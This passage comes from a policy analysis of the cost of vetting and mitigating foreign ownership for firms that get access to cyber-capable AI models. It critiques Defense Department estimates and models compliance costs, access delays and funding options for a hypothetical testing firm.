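The proposed rule on unclassified defence contracts would also lose this saving, because every bidder would have to file its ownership papers. The Department of Defense estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 entities, including 21,511 small businesses.

Officials started with the 3,774 companies that won contracts above $5 million in an average year, leaving out purely commercial purchases. They assumed two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each winner, and multiplied 3,774 by two and by five to get 37,740. But that calculation also gives five subcontractors to each losing bidder, and it leaves out the bidders themselves. Under the department's stated assumptions, the total would be 7,548 bidders plus 18,870 subcontractors, or 26,418. If losing bidders' subcontractors also had to file, it would be 45,288. Both totals depend mostly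 on round guesses about the number of bidders per award and subcontractors per company.

The department's cost figures are small:

| Item | Government estimate |
|---|---|
| Completing SF 328 | $7,352,560 |
| Using DCSA's online system | $712,281 |
| Checking before each bid that the information is current | $168,534 a year |
| Outside directors, separate networks and other mitigation | Not estimated |

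The first two figures come from existing approvals for the form and the system, so they may not measure what the rule would add. Even if all three were new costs, they would come to about $218 for each of the 37,740 entities. The third figure assumes that 7,548 bidders each check their information twice a year, at ten minutes and about $11 per check.

CODSIA disputes the ten-minute estimate because a company may need a lawyer, its parent company and its investors to confirm that its ownership information is complete. CODSIA also wants the department to count the costs of tracing owners, managing subcontractors, negotiating mitigation and losing business while DCSA works through its queue. It doesn't give its own total.

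CODSIA is probably right that ten minutes per check is too low an estimate, but a higher one would still leave the cost per bidder small. If each check took three hours at $200 an hour, the yearly total would rise from $168,534 to about $9 million, or $1,200 per bidder. That is a minor expense for a company seeking a contract worth over $5 million.

The serious omission, in the last row of the table, is the cost of mitigation. The department treats it as outside the scope of the rule, and Covington points out that this leaves open whether the government or the contractor would pay. The department also expects no significant economic effect on a substantial number of small firms, reasoning that the rule "simply" requires disclosure and, where needed, mitigation. But mitigation is not simple for a small firm that has to hire outside directors.

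### Three prices for Firm A

A firm's yearly cost of vetting can be estimated as:

annual cost = (directors × fee) + security staff + systems and audit

For Firm A, assume the following:

- Forty of its 60 employees use the AI model.
- A full-time employee costs $138,000 a year, which is the department's $66.23 an hour for 2,080 hours. An experienced security officer could cost a good deal more.
- An outside director costs $75,000 a year.
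- Lawyers charge $500 an hour.
- Separate sign-in and cloud accounts cost $50 per person per month.

If Firm A only had to submit a declaration, its staff would spend 40 hours a year tracing owners and updating the form, and a lawyer would spend ten hours checking it.

Adding monitoring would take a quarter of one employee's time to manage accounts and collect clients' permissions. Firm A would also pay $20,000 a year for a technical check, plus the cost of separate accounts for its 40 testers.

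Full mitigation would need three outside directors, a full-time security officer and a half-time technology control officer. The second-to-last column then covers separate systems for all 60 employees ($36,000), a half-time IT administrator to replace the holding company's staff ($69,000), audits ($45,000) and 100 hours of legal work ($50,000).

| Design | Directors | Security staff | Systems and audit | Yearly total |
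|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration only | $0 | $2,600 | $5,000 | $7,600 |
| Declaration and monitoring | $0 | $37,000 | $49,000 | $86,000 |
| Full mitigation | $225,000 | $207,000 | $200,000 | $632,000 |

One-off costs are extra. Negotiating a special security agreement (SSA) might take 300 hours of legal work, or $150,000.

Firm A's spending on AI is also a guess. It would spend $96,000 a year at $200 per tester per month, or $480,000 at $1,000 per tester per month, which assumes AI agents run for much of the day. A declaration would add between 2% and 8% to the cost of using the model. Monitoring would add 18% at the higher spending level and 90% at the lower. Full mitigation would cost more than the model at both levels, and over six times as much at the lower.

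The directors' fee is the least certain number, but even if all three directors worked for nothing, full mitigation would cost the light user $407,000, more than four times what it spent on the model. Without those fees, a heavy user would pay somewhat less for mitigation than for AI, which is still an unusually high overhead for software.

If Firm A already had an SSA for a classified contract, protecting the model accounts might add no more than the cost of the monitoring design. But the contract has to be large enough to cover the cost of the agreement. At a profit margin of 10%, Firm A would need about $6.3 million of classified work a year to cover $632,000, unless it could build the cost into its prices. That is just over half of the firm's total revenue of $12 million, assuming revenue of $200,000 per employee.

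### From one firm to a thousand

Anthropic has about 200 Glasswing partners, and OpenAI is targeting hundreds of teams. Many firms will be in both programmes, so 1,000 organizations is a generous round number for the combined total.

If all of them resembled Firm A, declarations would cost customers $7.6 million a year, monitoring $86 million and full mitigation $632 million. The actual members include some of the largest companies in the world, whose costs would be higher, though much smaller as a share of revenue. No one would impose outside directors on a firm with no foreign owner. If a tenth of the 1,000 needed full mitigation and the rest only monitoring, the total would be about $141 million, nearly as much as DCSA's industrial security budget for 12,500 facilities.

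AI developers would also have to pay reviewers. If those reviewers worked at the pace of DCSA's field staff, checking 1,000 customers once a year would take about 71 people and cost nearly $10 million. This estimate is probably too high, because checking a few accounts and permissions remotely should take less time than visiting a classified facility. Developers can afford it, since Anthropic accepted a far larger loss of revenue when it banned Chinese-owned customers.

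The same prices give some idea of the mitigation costs that the Department of Defense left out of its rule. If 2% of its 37,740 entities needed agreements as costly as Firm A's, mitigation would cost about $477 million a year, compared with roughly $8 million for the paperwork. Lighter measures would reduce the total, and many firms might need only a board resolution. But 2% could easily be too low, and the department could have published a range.

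### Who would drop out

Most of these costs barely depend on a firm's size. For a foreign-owned testing firm with ten employees and $2 million in revenue, three directors and one and a half security staff alone would cost $432,000, more than a fifth of revenue. For Firm A, the whole package would cost about 5% of revenue, which would be more than half its profit at a 10% margin. For a company with 10,000 employees, the directors' fees would be negligible.

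Small firms could also lose access even if developers don't charge them for vetting. Reviewing a customer might cost a developer up to $10,000 a year. The developer can absorb that if the customer spends $96,000 on the model, but it would lose money on a two-person consultancy that spends $5,000, and the easiest response is to turn the consultancy down.

Open-source maintainers, who look after freely available software, fit this vetting model worst. Many work alone and unpaid, with no company whose owners they could declare. They cannot afford $86,000 a year for monitoring, and 40 hours of paperwork would take them a full week of unpaid work. As individuals, they also cannot get the access tiers that help with exploit development, so they may have to rely on someone else to prove that a flaw in widely used software is dangerous.

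Foreign-owned defenders would pay more than their competitors for the same tool. If a policy required full mitigation for foreign-owned firms and monitoring for all others, British-owned Firm A would pay $546,000 a year more than an American-owned rival, or almost $14,000 per tester. It could raise its prices and lose clients, or use a weaker model and perhaps lose clients more slowly.

A hostile intelligence service could afford the price much more easily. Operation Zero agreed to pay up to $4 million for the tools that Peter Williams stole. By comparison, $632,000 a year for a respectable company with access to a strong hacking model is not expensive. High vetting costs therefore discourage honest firms more than dangerous ones, so a developer shouldn't assume that having fewer applicants makes the pool safer.

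### What a delay costs

If Firm A has to wait for access, flaws that its testers would have found with the model stay open longer. The harm depends on how soon an attacker also finds them. Suppose an attacker has a fixed chance *p* of discovering any particular flaw each week. The chance that an attacker discovers it during a wait of *t* weeks is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*.

| Wait for access | If *p* is 1% | If *p* is 5% |
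|---|---|---|
| 10 days, for a quick check by a developer | 1% | 7% |
| 25 working days, DCSA's limit for reviewing an unclassified contractor | 5% | 23% |
| 156 days, the average for a Secret clearance | 20% | 68% |
| 227 days, the average for a Top Secret clearance | 28% | 81% |

The weekly chances are invented, but both could be realistic for different software, and they should rise as attackers get better models. At 5% a week, an attacker will probably find the flaw first if Firm A is delayed by five months. The table assumes that Firm A would have found the flaw on its first day and that no other defender finds it in the meantime. The second assumption is often wrong for popular software, because hundreds of firms already use strong models. It is more plausible for a hospital's own network, where Firm A may be the only tester.

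The wait would also cost Firm A money. If the model saved each of the firm's 40 testers four hours a week, and the firm could sell those hours at $150 each, a 156-day wait would cost it about $528,000, close to the yearly price of full mitigation.

Delay also protects people when an applicant turns out to be dangerous, so the fastest policy is not necessarily the best. But investigating a few individuals takes up most of the time in a clearance, whereas an AI developer learns most of what it needs from a firm's documents, sign-in system and clients. It could finish those checks in days and keep monitoring the firm afterwards.

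The clearance system lets some companies start work on an interim clearance, so they lose less while they wait. CODSIA wants a similar option for unclassified contracts, either a grace period of, for example, 30 days after the government picks a winner, or a conditional award while mitigation is under way. Developers could give a firm access to their defensive tier as soon as its basic identity checks were complete, and withhold help with exploits until they knew who controlled it. Firm A's testers could start analysing malware and reviewing code while the holding company's administrators were being removed from the accounts.

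### Who could pay

Companies bear most of the cost of industrial security in the clearance system. They spent an estimated $1.49 billion on it in 2017, about nine times what DCSA spent on overseeing them in 2025. They presumably recover some of this through the prices they charge the government. Their share of the cost may grow, because DCSA has begun a pilot called Operation Torch that would have contractors' own staff do more of the security review work, according to GAO.

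A testing firm can also pass costs on to its clients. If Firm A did 300 tests a year at an average of $40,000 each, monitoring would add about $290 to the price of a test and full mitigation about $2,100. A bank would pay the extra $290 without objecting, but a rural hospital might not pay an extra $2,100.

If developers paid for vetting, they could spread the cost across all their customers, including those who never ask for cyber access. But they would also have a motive to make the checks cheap, and cheap checks favour well-known firms. An outside accreditor funded jointly by developers could reduce this problem, since it would earn the same fee whether or not it approved a firm.

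There is a good case for using public money to pay for vetting when the benefit goes mostly to people who aren't customers. A maintainer who fixes a flaw in a common software library, for example, protects millions of users without charging them. Homeland Security already has orders to help rural hospitals and similar operators get cybersecurity tools, and that help could reasonably include the cost of vetting the people who test their networks.

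A software foundation could hold accounts for many maintainers and run the monitoring itself. At Firm A's price of $86,000 a year, a foundation with 200 maintainers would pay $430 a year for each, though 200 users would need more supervision than 40. A government grant or a developer could cover several times that amount, and the maintainers would only have to prove who they are and which projects they work on.
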